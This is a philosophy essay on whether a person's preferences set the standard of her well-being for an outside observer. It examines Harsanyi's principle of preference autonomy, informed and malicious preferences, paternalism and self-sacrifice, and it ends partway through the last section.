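# Preferences and Well-Being: Can What a Person Wants Set the Standard for an Outside Observer?

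## Preference, desire, well-being and the outside observer

People who want to act well towards someone else usually start from what that person wants. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how good a guide this is. Some hold that a person's good is the satisfaction of her preferences, so anyone who knows what she prefers knows what would benefit her. Others treat her preferences as a fallible clue to her good. Some philosophers think preferences deserve attention whether or not satisfying them benefits anybody, and others want to know her reasons before giving her preferences weight. The dispute matters for every outside observer, meaning anyone who judges or acts on another's behalf from an impartial position, such as a moral judge, an official choosing between policies, or a system designed to help people.

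Suppose a retired teacher spends her savings on restoring the organ in her village church while her own house goes unheated. She knows the money would have paid for several warm winters, and she would make the same choice again. Her preference is therefore fairly clear, but what is good for her is much less clear. Her doctor, thinking of her chest, would say the heating, while a friend might say that the organ is the best thing in her life just now, and neither answer is unreasonable.

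What others owe her is a separate question. Suppose the parish has a hardship fund. Its trustees may well think they ought to pay for her heating oil but have no duty to pay for organ pipes, though she would much rather have the pipes. They might think so even if the friend is right that the pipes would do her more good. They may also think nobody is entitled to stop her.

### Preferences, desires and choices

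A preference ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) opens by defining preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because the ranking belongs to some agent, so the teacher can prefer the organ to the heating even if the heating is in fact better. They are comparative because a preference requires two items, whereas a single thing can be good or desirable on its own.

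Ordinary English is looser than that. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Daniel Hausman (2012) separates four things people mean by "preference". One is a comparison of enjoyments, as when somebody says that a dog prefers ground beef to dry food. Another is a judgement that one thing is better than another, either in a single respect or in the light of every relevant consideration. The third is favouring, as in hiring rules that give some group a better chance. The fourth is simply a choice, as when a waiter asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad. Hausman argues that economists should mean, and mostly do mean, a judgement that takes in every relevant consideration, or a "total comparative evaluation". Most of the argument about preferences and well-being also uses the word in this sense. The teacher may enjoy a warm sitting room far more than a draughty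 church and still, all things considered, rank the organ first.

A total ranking, however, takes in more than the person's own interests. The teacher is thinking of the congregation, and perhaps of a promise to a dead friend. Amartya Sen drew attention to such concerns in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one cannot tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. If "preference" covers everything that goes into her choice, it includes concerns that have no evident bearing on how well her own life goes.

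A desire is simpler than a preference. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi defines it as a favourable attitude towards one object, so to desire A is to prefer having A to not having it. The teacher desires both a restored organ and a warm house, but an observer can't tell from these two desires which she would give up. Harsanyi thinks that people have similar basic desires, such as comfort, health, friendship, knowledge and worthwhile accomplishment, but that their preferences differ because they set different priorities, for instance in dividing their time between job and family.

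Harsanyi objects to repairing this by saying that preferring the organ just means desiring it more strongly, because "stronger" has at least three meanings. A stronger desire may be one that is felt more intensely. It may be the one the person would prefer to have satisfied if she had to choose. Or it may be more effective, in that she actually pursues its object when the time comes.

Harsanyi's example is Jack, a heavy smoker. After much soul-searching, Jack decides that the pleasure of smoking is not worth the long-run risk to his health, and that he should quit. He seeks medical help, which Harsanyi takes as a sign that he means it. Yet when the urge comes he can seldom resist. Judged by his behavior, his desire to quit is not stronger than his desire to smoke, and judged by felt intensity it probably isn't either. It is stronger only in the sense that he would rather have it satisfied,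 and the only way to establish that is to establish what he prefers. So anyone who defines preference by strength of desire either uses the wrong kind of strength or defines preference in terms of itself. Harsanyi concludes that nobody can derive a measure of utility from desires alone, and he complains that philosophers who write about "desire theories" of well-being ought to call them preference theories.

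Jack is also a problem for the idea that choices reveal preferences. An observer who only watched him light up would conclude that he prefers to smoke. Hausman writes that total rankings determine choices unless there is "a blunder in execution", and one can defend this claim by calling every cigarette a blunder. But if Jack blunders twenty times a day, his choices are a poor guide to his ranking. The same could be true of the teacher, in the opposite direction, if she kept turning up the thermostat and regretting it.

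Economists worked with happiness before they worked with preference. For W. S. Jevons in the 1870s, as for the utilitarians before him, utility was the balance of pleasure over pain in a person's life, and people's economic behaviour was an attempt to maximise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the change began with Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility a way of representing it. A utility function U assigns numbers to outcomes so that U(X) ≥ U(Y) exactly when the person ranks X at least as high as Y. This requires her ranking to cover all the outcomes and to be transitive (if X is at least as high as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as high as Z). Any other numbers in the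 same order would represent the ranking equally well. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive from preferences numbers whose differences also carry information, but these numbers still represent preferences and do not measure a feeling. Paul Samuelson had proposed in 1938 to drop mental states altogether and define preference by choice, but most economists have not gone that far.

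### Three theories of well-being

Well-being, or welfare, is what is ultimately good for a person. "Ultimately" excludes mere means, so money for heating oil is not part of anyone's well-being, though warmth might be. "Good for" distinguishes what benefits a person from what is good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to a development charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it helps, but may or may not be good for the giver. Likewise, restoring the organ may be admirable and may benefit the village, but it doesn't follow that the teacher's own life goes better. Philosophers mostly follow Parfit's (1984) *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* in dividing theories of well-being into hedonism, desire or preference theories, and objective-list theories.

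Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. For a hedonist, the cold house is bad for the teacher so far as it makes her miserable, and the organ is good for her so far as she enjoys it or enjoys thinking about it. But the pleasures of quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no common quality of feeling. Parfit suggests that they are alike because people want them while having them, and he calls the resulting view preference-hedonism. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. For a preference-hedonist, thinking in torment was better for him, even though it was less pleasant. Both versions of hedonism count only experience. Robert Nozick attacked this with his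 experience machine, which would give someone the experience of, say, writing a great novel while she lay plugged into it. He thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, since people want to do things and to be a certain way. Hedonists can answer that this intuition is useful even if it is false, because pleasure comes more easily to people who aim at something else.

On preference-satisfaction theories, a person's well-being consists in the satisfaction of her preferences. A preference is satisfied if the preferred state of affairs occurs, even if the person feels no satisfaction, as Roberto Fumagalli (2025) explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. If the builders finish the organ while the teacher is in hospital and nobody tells her, her preference is still satisfied. Parfit gives the example of someone who strongly wants other people not to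 deceive him. On this kind of theory, he is worse off if they do, even if he never finds out. Much of the theory's appeal comes from a thought that Chris Heathwood (2014) sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*: it is hard to believe that we can benefit someone by giving her things in which she will never take any interest. Versions of the theory differ over whether to count the preferences a person has or those she would have if she were better informed.

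Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's example list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty, and his bad things include betrayal and the loss of liberty. Such a list need not favour the heating, since Parfit's includes beauty but not comfort. The theory has an advantage in the case of John Rawls's grass-counter, a brilliant mathematician who knows all the options and prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. A list theorist can say that this life is a poor one for him, while a preference theorist has to accept that it is the best one or find some fault in the preference. Critics find objective lists élitist. Defenders can reply that a theory may be both élitist and true, put autonomy on the list, or hold that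 the listed goods benefit only people who also want or enjoy them.

All three kinds of theorist can agree about most actual lives, since most people want friends and enjoy having them, but they disagree about the explanation. The preference theorist holds that being deceived is bad for a person because he does not want it, while the list theorist holds that he does not want it because it is bad for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues against the preference theorist, quoting Aristotle's line that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire". People want to write a great novel, on this view, because they think it worth doing. The teacher would no doubt say the same of restoring her organ. But a preference theorist can grant that she wants it restored because she thinks it worth restoring, and still deny that its worth makes the restoration good *for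 her*. Harsanyi argues that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures with no desire for company, however well they understood its uses.

### What the observer has to settle

Suppose one of these theories is true and the trustees of the hardship fund know which. They then know what a person's good consists in, but they still have to find out what they can about this particular woman's good and decide what to promote. People arguing about preferences often slip from one of these questions to another.

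"She knows best what is good for her" is a claim about knowledge. A hedonist can accept it, because a person knows her own pleasures better than anyone else does, and so can a list theorist who thinks that trustees are bad at judging what is good for strangers. It does not support the idea that her preferences *make* things good for her. Harsanyi distinguishes the two ideas in the case of Peter, a gifted young man who chooses a career in history over one in mathematics. An outside observer may rightly think that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job. But an observer who says that Peter has chosen wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable is making a claim about what Peter's good consists in. Harsanyi rejects that claim because Peter has no wish to choose by that standard.

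A view about what is good for someone also doesn't settle what others should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a person could combine a highly elitist conception of well-being with a strict ban on paternalism. Harsanyi similarly thinks that he has no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, but also no right to use force to stop the alcoholic from drinking. The trustees also face questions of fairness. If two houses are cold and there is only enough oil for one, they can't work out whose turn it is from an account of the teacher's good.

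Preferences could enter the trustees' deliberations in four ways. First, if preferences constitute a person's good, the trustees benefit the teacher by bringing about what she prefers, and the pipes are a better present than the oil. Harsanyi holds a view of this kind, for informed preferences. Heathwood describes how economists arrived at it. In 1920 A. C. Pigou still took welfare to consist of states of consciousness, and he proposed to measure them indirectly, in money, through people's desires. Later welfare economists kept the measure but dropped the states of mind, and took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences. Fumagalli notes that some economists now say they posit no substantive link between preferences and welfare, and use "welfare" as a technical term for a preference ranking. That is consistent, but it gives the trustees no reason to care about welfare in this sense.

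Pigou himself treats preferences only as evidence of well-being. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that this is the best reason for policy to respond to them, and that there is little reason to satisfy them when they are not good evidence. The teacher's preference seems to be weak evidence about her own good, because she was not thinking about her own good when she formed it.

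An observer can also give weight to preferences directly, without relying on a theory of well-being. He may think, with Hume, that basic preferences are passions, neither rational nor irrational. The teacher's desire for the organ then counts for something, and how much it counts depends on how it compares with what other people want. On this view, the trustees don't have to argue with the doctor about what is good for the teacher, but they can no longer say that they are refusing her the organ for her own sake.

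Or preferences may have authority only when reasons support them. In that case the trustees will ask the teacher why the organ matters. They can weigh her answer if she tells them that the village has no other instrument and that the school choir sings there, but not if she can only repeat that she wants it very much. An observer who asks for reasons may also hope to do without a theory of well-being. T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that people have duties to benefit others in specific ways, such as relieving their pain, but no general duty of benevolence that would call for such a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these duties compete. Someone who cannot fulfil all of them, like a trustee who can afford the oil or the pipes but not both, has to weigh the benefits against one another and needs the notion of well-being to do so.

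## Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy

Harsanyi advises anyone who has to weigh benefits for another person to look to that person's own preferences. The best-known wording comes from his 1977 paper *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, which Sen and Williams reprinted in their 1982 collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond*. Harsanyi writes there that when we decide what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He calls this the principle of preference autonomy.

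In his 1977 paper, Harsanyi defends utilitarianism, so he has to say what utility is. Nineteenth-century utilitarians defined it as pleasure, and G. E. Moore defined it as "mental states of intrinsic worth", such as those that go with philosophy or friendship. Harsanyi defines each person's utility by her preferences, and claims that only this version of utilitarianism is consistent with the principle of preference autonomy. The principle's role in his theory is limited to determining what counts as good for each person, before anyone adds up or compares utilities.

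The word "ultimate" matters because Harsanyi grants that a person may irrationally want something that is bad for him. He thinks saying so makes sense only if it means that the person's preferences "at some deeper level" conflict with what he is now trying to achieve. If a friend tells the retired teacher that restoring the organ is bad for her, the friend must mean that it gets in the way of something she herself cares about more.

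### The case against happiness

Harsanyi argues mainly against hedonism. In his 1992 paper, he argues that people want outcomes in the world as well as pleasant states of mind, and that they want to have these things rather than merely believe they have them. A man who wants his colleagues' respect may think he has it while they laugh at him behind his back. He feels exactly as he would if they respected him, but he doesn't have what he wanted. Harsanyi thinks people also want their happiness to come from how things are, not from an illusion.

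He also appeals to altruism. If people did everything for their own happiness, parents who make great sacrifices for their children would be making them for themselves, which he calls absurd. Many people also want to accomplish something worthwhile as well as to be happy. Pleasure itself often depends on an earlier desire. Fans enjoy their team's victory only because they wanted the team to win.

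These arguments are less damaging to hedonism than Harsanyi supposes. The one about parents refutes the theory that people are always motivated by their own happiness, but a hedonist about well-being needn't believe that. She can agree that parents aim at their children's happiness and still say that the parents' own good consists in the parents' own happiness. Similarly, she can say that the fans' desire explains their pleasure, but that the pleasure is what benefits them. The argument from false belief is better, though Harsanyi weakens it by adding that false beliefs are dangerous because they lead to bad decisions, which any hedonist would accept.

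The arguments do establish that people's preferences extend well beyond their own happiness. But concluding that their *good* also extends beyond it requires assuming that preferences settle what is good for people, which is the principle itself. The case against happiness is therefore mostly an account of what the principle implies, and the principle needs support from elsewhere.

Happiness still counts on Harsanyi's view, since people want it, but how much it counts depends on their preferences. He expects most people to give pleasures that rest on false beliefs less weight than other pleasures, but even here the weight depends on each person's informed preferences. So if the man with the mocking colleagues would, on full reflection, prefer a comfortable illusion to an uncomfortable truth, the illusion is better for him.

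In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that the reasoning that takes Harsanyi from actual to informed preferences leads to happiness if one follows it to the end. Part of his case is that people's informed preferences can depart from their own happiness because they care about the welfare of others, and that a utilitarian who adds up such preferences counts the same welfare more than once. This is a serious problem for adding up preferences, but it doesn't help the hedonist with the case of the man whose colleagues laugh at him, because the man's wish for respect concerns his own life.

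### Informed, mistaken and spurious preferences

Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medication A is the best treatment, and B would do almost nothing against his type of pneumonia. But Ron believes that B is the best treatment, so his actual preference is for B. Harsanyi says that Ron's informed preference is for A, because he would prefer A if he knew the medical facts. The preference for B is mistaken, and if Ron takes B he acts against his true interests.

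This case is easy because Ron wants to recover and is wrong only about the means, so nobody has to correct his aims. Harsanyi's definitions cover much more. In the 1977 paper, he distinguishes "manifest" preferences, which a person's behaviour reveals, from "true" ones. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning, or strong emotions that hinder rational choice. True preferences are those the person would have if he had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

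By 1992 Harsanyi had replaced "true" with "informed", a word he took from the philosopher James Griffin, because he thought the definition really depended on information. In his new, shorter definition, an informed preference is one the person would have if he had all the relevant information and had made full use of it. Harsanyi also calls an actual preference informed if it agrees with this hypothetical one, and mistaken if it disagrees. The conditions in the definition may never be met, so nobody can observe informed preferences directly, and Harsanyi calls them theoretical constructs.

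Harsanyi's principle gives preferences great authority, but he still corrects them because he thinks it would be absurd to have the same duty to help people with their utterly unreasonable wants as with their reasonable ones. A hedonist can simply say that a want is unreasonable if its object won't bring pleasure, but Harsanyi needs to explain what makes a want unreasonable by appealing only to the person's own preferences.

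Giving a person better information won't correct all of his preferences. A neurotic who washes his hands extremely often may know everything there is to know about germs. The clause about state of mind in Harsanyi's 1977 definition might have covered this case. In 1992 he adds a separate requirement that preferences be genuine, and calls those that fail it spurious. The hand-washer acts voluntarily to some extent, so in a sense he prefers to wash, but at a deeper level he is giving in to a compulsion that goes against what he really prefers. Harsanyi's other class of spurious preferences comes from self-deception. Some people pretend to have preferences that they consider fashionable or sophisticated, and may eventually convince themselves or lose track of what they really prefer. Harsanyi refuses to regard either class as real preferences.

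He puts Rawls's grass-counter here too. He admits that it can be hard to tell a very unusual preference from a psychological disturbance, but says that the more pointless the behaviour looks, the more plausible it is that a disturbance explains it. That seems fair as a rule of evidence. But the hand-washer may well wish that he could stop, and then his own preferences supply a reason to discount the washing. The grass-counter, as Rawls describes him, has no such wish. If he says calmly that he knows the alternatives and likes counting grass, and doctors find no compulsion, the only remaining objection to his preference is that other people see no point in it. Under the principle, an observer can't use that as a criterion. I think Harsanyi would have done better to say that such a man is very unlikely to exist, and that if he does exist, counting grass is good for him.

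### The addict's considered judgement

A drug addict can be fully informed. He can know that the drug reduces his control over his life and may ruin his health, work and family, and also know how much he enjoys it and how unpleasant withdrawal would be. Harsanyi says that to find out the addict's true interests, we have to find out his own well-considered judgement. If he seriously decides to break the habit, his relapses don't show what he prefers, just as Jack's cigarettes didn't, and since he has considered the facts carefully, quitting is also his informed preference. If he considers them just as carefully and decides to carry on, observers have to accept that carrying on is better for him.

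Harsanyi applies the same rule to terminally ill patients who become addicted to painkillers. Most of them will presumably want to keep taking the drugs, while Freud did not want strong painkillers at all. The rule supports both choices because it makes the patient's own judgement decisive.

It also explains why Harsanyi rejects a rival test by the philosopher Richard Brandt. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly pictures, as vividly as he can, the consequences of satisfying the desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. An addict's craving might survive this treatment and so count as rational, even if he had concluded that he would be much better off without it. Harsanyi asks why an addict should let an arbitrary psychological procedure overrule his own judgement. If the therapy fails to remove the craving, the addict can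 try medication or hypnosis.

Harsanyi says the addict judges that he would be *better off* without the drug. But if being better off consists in satisfying one's informed preferences, it is unclear what the addict is trying to get right when he makes this judgement. Sen and Williams make the point more generally. "Whatever is most valuable" is a reasonable answer when someone asks what he should choose, but if he asks what is most valuable to him, "whatever I would choose" seems to leave the question without content, and adding "with full understanding" doesn't fix this.

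Harsanyi has a partial reply in his account of reasoned preferences. When we compare two outcomes, he says, we have reasons to prefer each, and we decide which set of reasons we find more important. On this account, the addict weighs euphoria and the dread of withdrawal against his health and his family, and uses "better off" to express the result. The addict doesn't need a prior measure of well-being to do this. But many former addicts would say they *found out* that the drug had been bad for them all along. Harsanyi can accept this if they mean that they learned new facts, or finally took in ones they already knew. If they mean anything more, he has to say that they have misdescribed what happened.

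### Two grounds for the principle

Harsanyi states his reasons for the principle most directly in a note to the 1992 paper. He says the requirement to define a person's interests by her own informed preferences is both moral and epistemological.

The moral argument concerns mentally competent adults. Such a person has her own preferences about how to live. If we define her good by our preferences and value judgements, we ask her to live by ours instead. Imposing on her in that way is morally unacceptable, so we have to define her good by her own preferences.

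The argument is weak where it moves from defining what is good for someone to asking something of them. A list theorist who thinks that the teacher would be better off in a warm house isn't asking her to do anything. Harsanyi himself separates what is in Ron's interest from what others may do about it, so he is badly placed to argue that a definition alone imposes on anybody. Even if it did, that would be a reason to keep the definition out of public life rather than evidence that it is false.

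The argument has more force against officials, since they act on their definitions. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, the political theorist Álvaro de Vita imagines an official who has to give a basket of goods to one of two people in similar circumstances. One of them tends to drink and might trade the basket for alcohol. Under the principle, the official may not favour the other because temperance is a better preference than drunkenness. De Vita rejects the principle, but he thinks much of its appeal comes from this refusal to let public authorities say "I know what's best for you".

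Harsanyi considers the epistemological argument more fundamental. Anyone who defines another person's real interests by an outside standard needs rational grounds for doing so, which requires convincing arguments that this standard is superior to the person's own. Harsanyi finds it hard to see how anybody could produce such arguments, or even what their logical structure could be. So nobody has rational grounds for using an outside standard.

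Harsanyi's example is Peter, the young man who chose history over mathematics. Peter has a gift for abstract reasoning, which is a reason to choose mathematics, but he is more interested in human behaviour in past ages and expects history to give him a more satisfying life. An observer who thinks that he has overrated his talent, or that his interest will fade, is in effect saying that he would have chosen differently if he had known more. An observer who argues that mathematics is intrinsically superior is not making that claim, so the principle rules out her criticism. If Peter did wish to do the most valuable work he could, she would be free to raise the point, because she would then be judging his choice by his own standard.

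Harsanyi allows one other standard for judging choices, the morally protected interests of other people. Peter is morally free to choose either career. If he had promised to support a sick brother on a mathematician's salary, an observer could criticise him for breaking the promise. But her criticism would be that he had wronged his brother, and the choice might still be the better one for Peter.

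Harsanyi frames the epistemological argument as a contest between our value judgements and the other person's. A list theorist will say that this leaves out her position, since she doesn't claim that friendship is good for Peter because *she* values it. Harsanyi does have something to say to her. He asks how we could recognise the "nonnatural qualities" that Moore and, on his reading, Griffin rely on, how we know that they exist, and why they should guide us if they do. But she can ask in return what shows that Peter's informed preferences are the superior standard. Harsanyi treats them as the default until somebody argues for a replacement, and he needs to give some defence of that default.

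The best defence I can find for it is Railton's principle, which Heathwood calls internalism about well-being. It holds that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what he would find compelling or attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. This rules out benefits that a well-informed Peter would not find at all compelling or attractive, but it doesn't follow that his preferences *measure* his benefits. Sen and Williams draw a parallel distinction about moral importance. It may be that a thing matters only if someone desires it, even though the extent of the desire doesn't determine how much it matters. One could likewise grant Railton's principle and hold that Peter, who would find both careers attractive, would be better off in the one he ranks second. Harsanyi's claim that preferences are the *ultimate* criterion rules this out, so he needs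 more than Railton's principle to support it.

### How much of the observer's judgement enters

An observer who accepts the principle has to find out what somebody else would prefer under hypothetical conditions. Harsanyi suggests two methods. The observer can start from the person's actual preferences. If option A has important advantages over option B by his own standards and no significant drawbacks, but he doesn't know this, she can be fairly confident that he would prefer A if he did. Or she can look at what other knowledgeable people value. If most people who know some benefit from experience value it highly, then someone who shows no interest in it would probably value it too if he were better informed. Harsanyi makes an exception for people with a special disability that prevents them from taking full advantage of the benefit, such as great difficulty in making friends.

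The second method needs care because it makes anyone with unusual tastes look either ignorant or disabled, and a contented hermit may be neither. Harsanyi presents the method only as a reasonable assumption, and an observer who remembers this will drop the assumption on learning that the hermit knows what company is like.

Another problem is that the definition refers to correct information, but no observer has direct access to it. Harsanyi concludes that an observer can only work out what the person would prefer if his beliefs were correct *as judged by the best information she has*, which may contain errors. She also has to use her own probabilities, not his, when she considers how his life might go. Two observers with different information will therefore define the same person's informed preferences differently. The person himself, going by his own best information, will find that his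 informed preferences coincide with the preferences he already has.

Taken literally, this has the strange result that Ron and his doctor don't really disagree when she says his informed preference is for A and he says it is for B, because each is right by their own definition. It seems better to say that Ron has one informed preference, which depends on the actual medical facts, and that he and the doctor have different *estimates* of it. The doctor's is better because she knows more about pneumonia. On this reading, the observer's judgement affects the estimate but not the standard.

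Sen and Williams point out that a "true" preference, in Harsanyi's sense, need not be one that anybody actually has, so a policy could be correct by this standard and still always leave people dissatisfied. This is far from simply giving people what they want. Sen and Williams add that a government that seriously tried to discover people's true preferences would need institutions to do so, and that these institutions would themselves shape the preferences. De Vita argues that distinguishing manifest from true preferences opens the way to paternalism, because a policy-maker will be tempted to start from the outcome he favours and then declare that it matches what people would "really" prefer.

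The economist James Mirrlees, writing in the same volume as Harsanyi, gives an example of how this could happen. A person may be unshakably convinced that more money would always make him better off. Yet there may be good evidence that, beyond some point, money leads people like him into alcoholism and excessive self-concern, which he would dislike if he understood them. Mirrlees thinks such facts should change how we assess the person's good, provided there is some basis for saying he would come to agree if he fully understood them. Because his conviction is unshakable, the observer can't check whether he would agree by asking him.

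Ron can be asked. The doctor can tell him about his type of pneumonia and see whether he changes his mind. This suggests a rough way to keep the observer honest: she should be able to name the fact that the person is missing, and expect him to change his preference once he learns it. If he learns it and doesn't change, she has to accept his preference or claim that he hasn't made "full use" of the information. The more often she makes that claim, the less reason anyone has to believe that she is reporting his preferences rather than her own. (There are further doubts about whether full information is a good standard in the first place, but they would arise even for an observer who knew everything.)

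### Malicious preferences

Some people want others to suffer. Harsanyi doesn't claim that better information would always remove this desire, and Heathwood agrees that it is hard to see why it must. The 1977 paper therefore adds a second kind of correction. Utilitarians should exclude some preferences from social utility altogether, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even though they may be a person's true preferences.

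A utilitarian who counts such preferences can usually still condemn what the sadist does, because the victim's suffering outweighs his satisfaction. An example in *Evil pleasure* shows why many people find that inadequate. When several men commit a rape together, the calculation condemns them, but each additional man's pleasure counts slightly in the crime's favour. Most people think that each additional man makes it worse. Some utilitarians have tried to show that the sadist gains little or nothing. Geoffrey Scarre, for instance, has argued that sadistic pleasures undermine the self-respect that happiness requires. *Scarre on Evil Pleasures* (2009), a reply to him, accepts only that they partly undermine it. Harsanyi can't use Scarre's defence in any case, because he doesn't measure a person's good by happiness.

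Harsanyi's own reason for excluding hostile preferences is that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards X cannot oblige me to help X hurt Y out of sheer ill will. X remains a member of the moral community, he argues, but the hostile part of X's personality is excluded from it, so X's hostile preferences should not count when we define social utility.

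Sen and Williams raise several objections, one of them technical. Harsanyi measures utility by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which derives a single scale from a person's whole consistent set of preferences, including preferences between gambles. It isn't obvious how to remove the malicious preferences and keep the scale. Let x be Ann's income and y her neighbour's misfortune. If Ann's utility is U = x + y, the observer can delete y and keep x. But if she enjoys her income more when her neighbour is doing badly, her utility might be U = x(1 + y). An extra unit of income is then worth 1 to her if the observer holds y at 0, and 2 if he holds it at 1. He can't determine from her preferences as they stand which figure to use when he compares her claims with other people's.

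Sen and Williams's other objections concern what counts as antisocial. Harsanyi presumably doesn't mean every preference whose satisfaction frustrates somebody else, since that would include wanting to win a race. He might mean preferences that refer negatively to other people's preferences, but many moral attitudes do that, including his own disapproval of envy. Someone who wants murderers to suffer because he believes they deserve it will say that he is moved by justice, while a utilitarian may see only ill will. Sen and Williams worry that one could go on to exclude every preference that comes from a non-utilitarian outlook because it rests on confused thinking. They conclude that the motive for excluding antisocial preferences is a simple moral one, which no purely formal condition on preferences can capture.

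Harsanyi partly concedes this. In a footnote, he mentions Leonard Nelson, a German philosopher who thought that we need to respect only people's *legitimate* interests. Harsanyi complains that Nelson gave no clear criterion, and says that a satisfactory theory of legitimacy would be a major step forward, but he doesn't offer one.

So the critics are right that the exclusion needs a standard which preferences don't supply, but this may not refute the principle of preference autonomy. The principle is about what is good for a person, while the exclusion is about what others should count when they decide what to do. Harsanyi can say that hurting Y would be good for X, but that nobody else has any reason to promote this good. A late restatement, *A preference-based theory of well-being and a rule-utilitarian theory of morality* (Harsanyi, 1998), treats having a good life from one's own point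 of view and having one from a moral point of view as separate problems, with goodwill belonging to the second.

One drawback of this defence is that social utility no longer adds up everything that is good for people. Harsanyi's argument also doesn't cover every case. Suppose an earthquake injures Y, and X, who had longed for something like this, gets his wish. Nobody helped X, so it is irrelevant that nobody had a duty to help him. The exclusion implies that an impartial observer should not count X's satisfied preference as even a small consolation in an otherwise bad event. I share that intuition, but Harsanyi supports it only by stating that X's hostile side has no claim to a hearing, which is exactly what someone who disagrees would dispute. By 1992 Harsanyi also wanted to exclude all external preferences from social utility, including kind ones, which would exclude malicious preferences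 without any appeal to goodwill.

### When others may interfere

Despite its name, the principle of preference autonomy protects people's freedom to choose only indirectly. Sen and Williams point out that someone who values autonomy values people's *ability to choose*, whereas Harsanyi's theory assigns value to what they choose or would choose. If a doctor secretly swapped Ron's pills for the medication he would have preferred if informed, Harsanyi's definition of Ron's interests would give no reason to object, unless Ron also prefers that doctors not deceive him.

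Harsanyi discusses interference separately, in a note to Ron's case. "Positive" paternalism means using coercion to stop people from harming themselves. He thinks a democratic society may do this only if the behaviour would inflict "utterly intolerable damage" on the person or seriously damage innocent bystanders. (Protecting bystanders isn't really paternalism, but he lists the two together.) "Negative" paternalism means refusing to help with or subsidise activities that we consider against the person's interests, which we are generally free to do. His remark about the alcoholic's next drink rests on this distinction. On the same view, Ron's doctor may refuse to prescribe B. Whether she may force A on him depends on whether dying of pneumonia counts as utterly intolerable damage when a competent adult brings it on himself by mistake, and Harsanyi doesn't say.

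Other parts of Harsanyi's theory could support these limits, though he doesn't derive them from the principle. In the 1977 paper, he assigns a positive utility V to free personal choice to explain why morality doesn't regulate every minute of our lives. Suppose one course of action would produce outcomes worth W₁ and another would produce less, W₂. Harsanyi holds that the second is still permissible if W₂ + V ≥ W₁, so a person may sometimes read a novel when she could be doing more good elsewhere. If people value free choice this much, an official who overrules them for their own good deprives them of something they value and should count that loss against doing so. Harsanyi is also a rule utilitarian, who asks what would happen if everyone knew a given rule was in force. If patients knew that doctors would overrule them whenever they seemed mistaken, some would avoid seeking care.

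People who agree about informed preferences can therefore disagree about policy. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler defend "libertarian paternalism", which steers people towards better choices while leaving the other options open, for example by automatically enrolling employees in a pension plan that they are free to leave. Mozaffar Qizilbash argues in *Informed Preference Consequentialism, Contractarianism and Libertarian Paternalism* that their proposal implicitly relies on an informed-preference view of welfare. Harsanyi held a variant of this view, but automatic enrolment is neither coercion nor a refusal to help, so his two categories don't settle whether he should have approved of it.

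## Preferences about things beyond one's own life

Harsanyi makes a person's informed preferences the criterion of what is good for her, but people have informed preferences about many things besides their own lives. Heathwood quotes Parfit's example of meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, even though it didn't affect anything he did or felt. Parfit finds this implausible.

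In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (1998), the philosopher David Sobel asks whether you would rather have 10,000 acres of rain forest preserved or get an important boost to your career. Someone could choose the forest, follow its fate in the news for years and never regret her choice, while agreeing that the career boost would have been better *for her*. Rich people who vote for higher taxes on the rich often say, similarly, that lower taxes would be better for them. A preference theorist therefore has to say which of a person's preferences bear on her own good. Philosophers call this the scope problem.

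Harsanyi doubts that the problem of preferences about things beyond one's own life needs a special solution. He calls preferences about the distant future or remote parts of the universe "extraneous", and he expects a sensible person to give them such low priority that they have virtually no effect on her utility. That may be true of preferences about remote galaxies, but the person in Sobel's example ranks the forest above her own career, and she doesn't seem any less sensible for it.

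### Why self-sacrifice disappears

On what Sobel calls an "inclusive" account, all of a person's informed preferences count toward her well-being. If she prefers x to y, all things considered, then x makes her life go better than y, whatever her reason for preferring it. In 1980 Mark Overvold argued that such an account makes self-sacrifice impossible. An act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed, and not in the agent's best interest. But if the act is voluntary, it is the one she most wants to do, and if she is also well informed, an inclusive theorist has to say that it is best for her.

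Let W(x) be how well a person's life goes if she does x. If she freely and knowingly does x when she could have done y, she prefers x to y, so on an inclusive account W(x) > W(y). Self-sacrifice requires that W(x) < W(y), so on this account she can't sacrifice herself.

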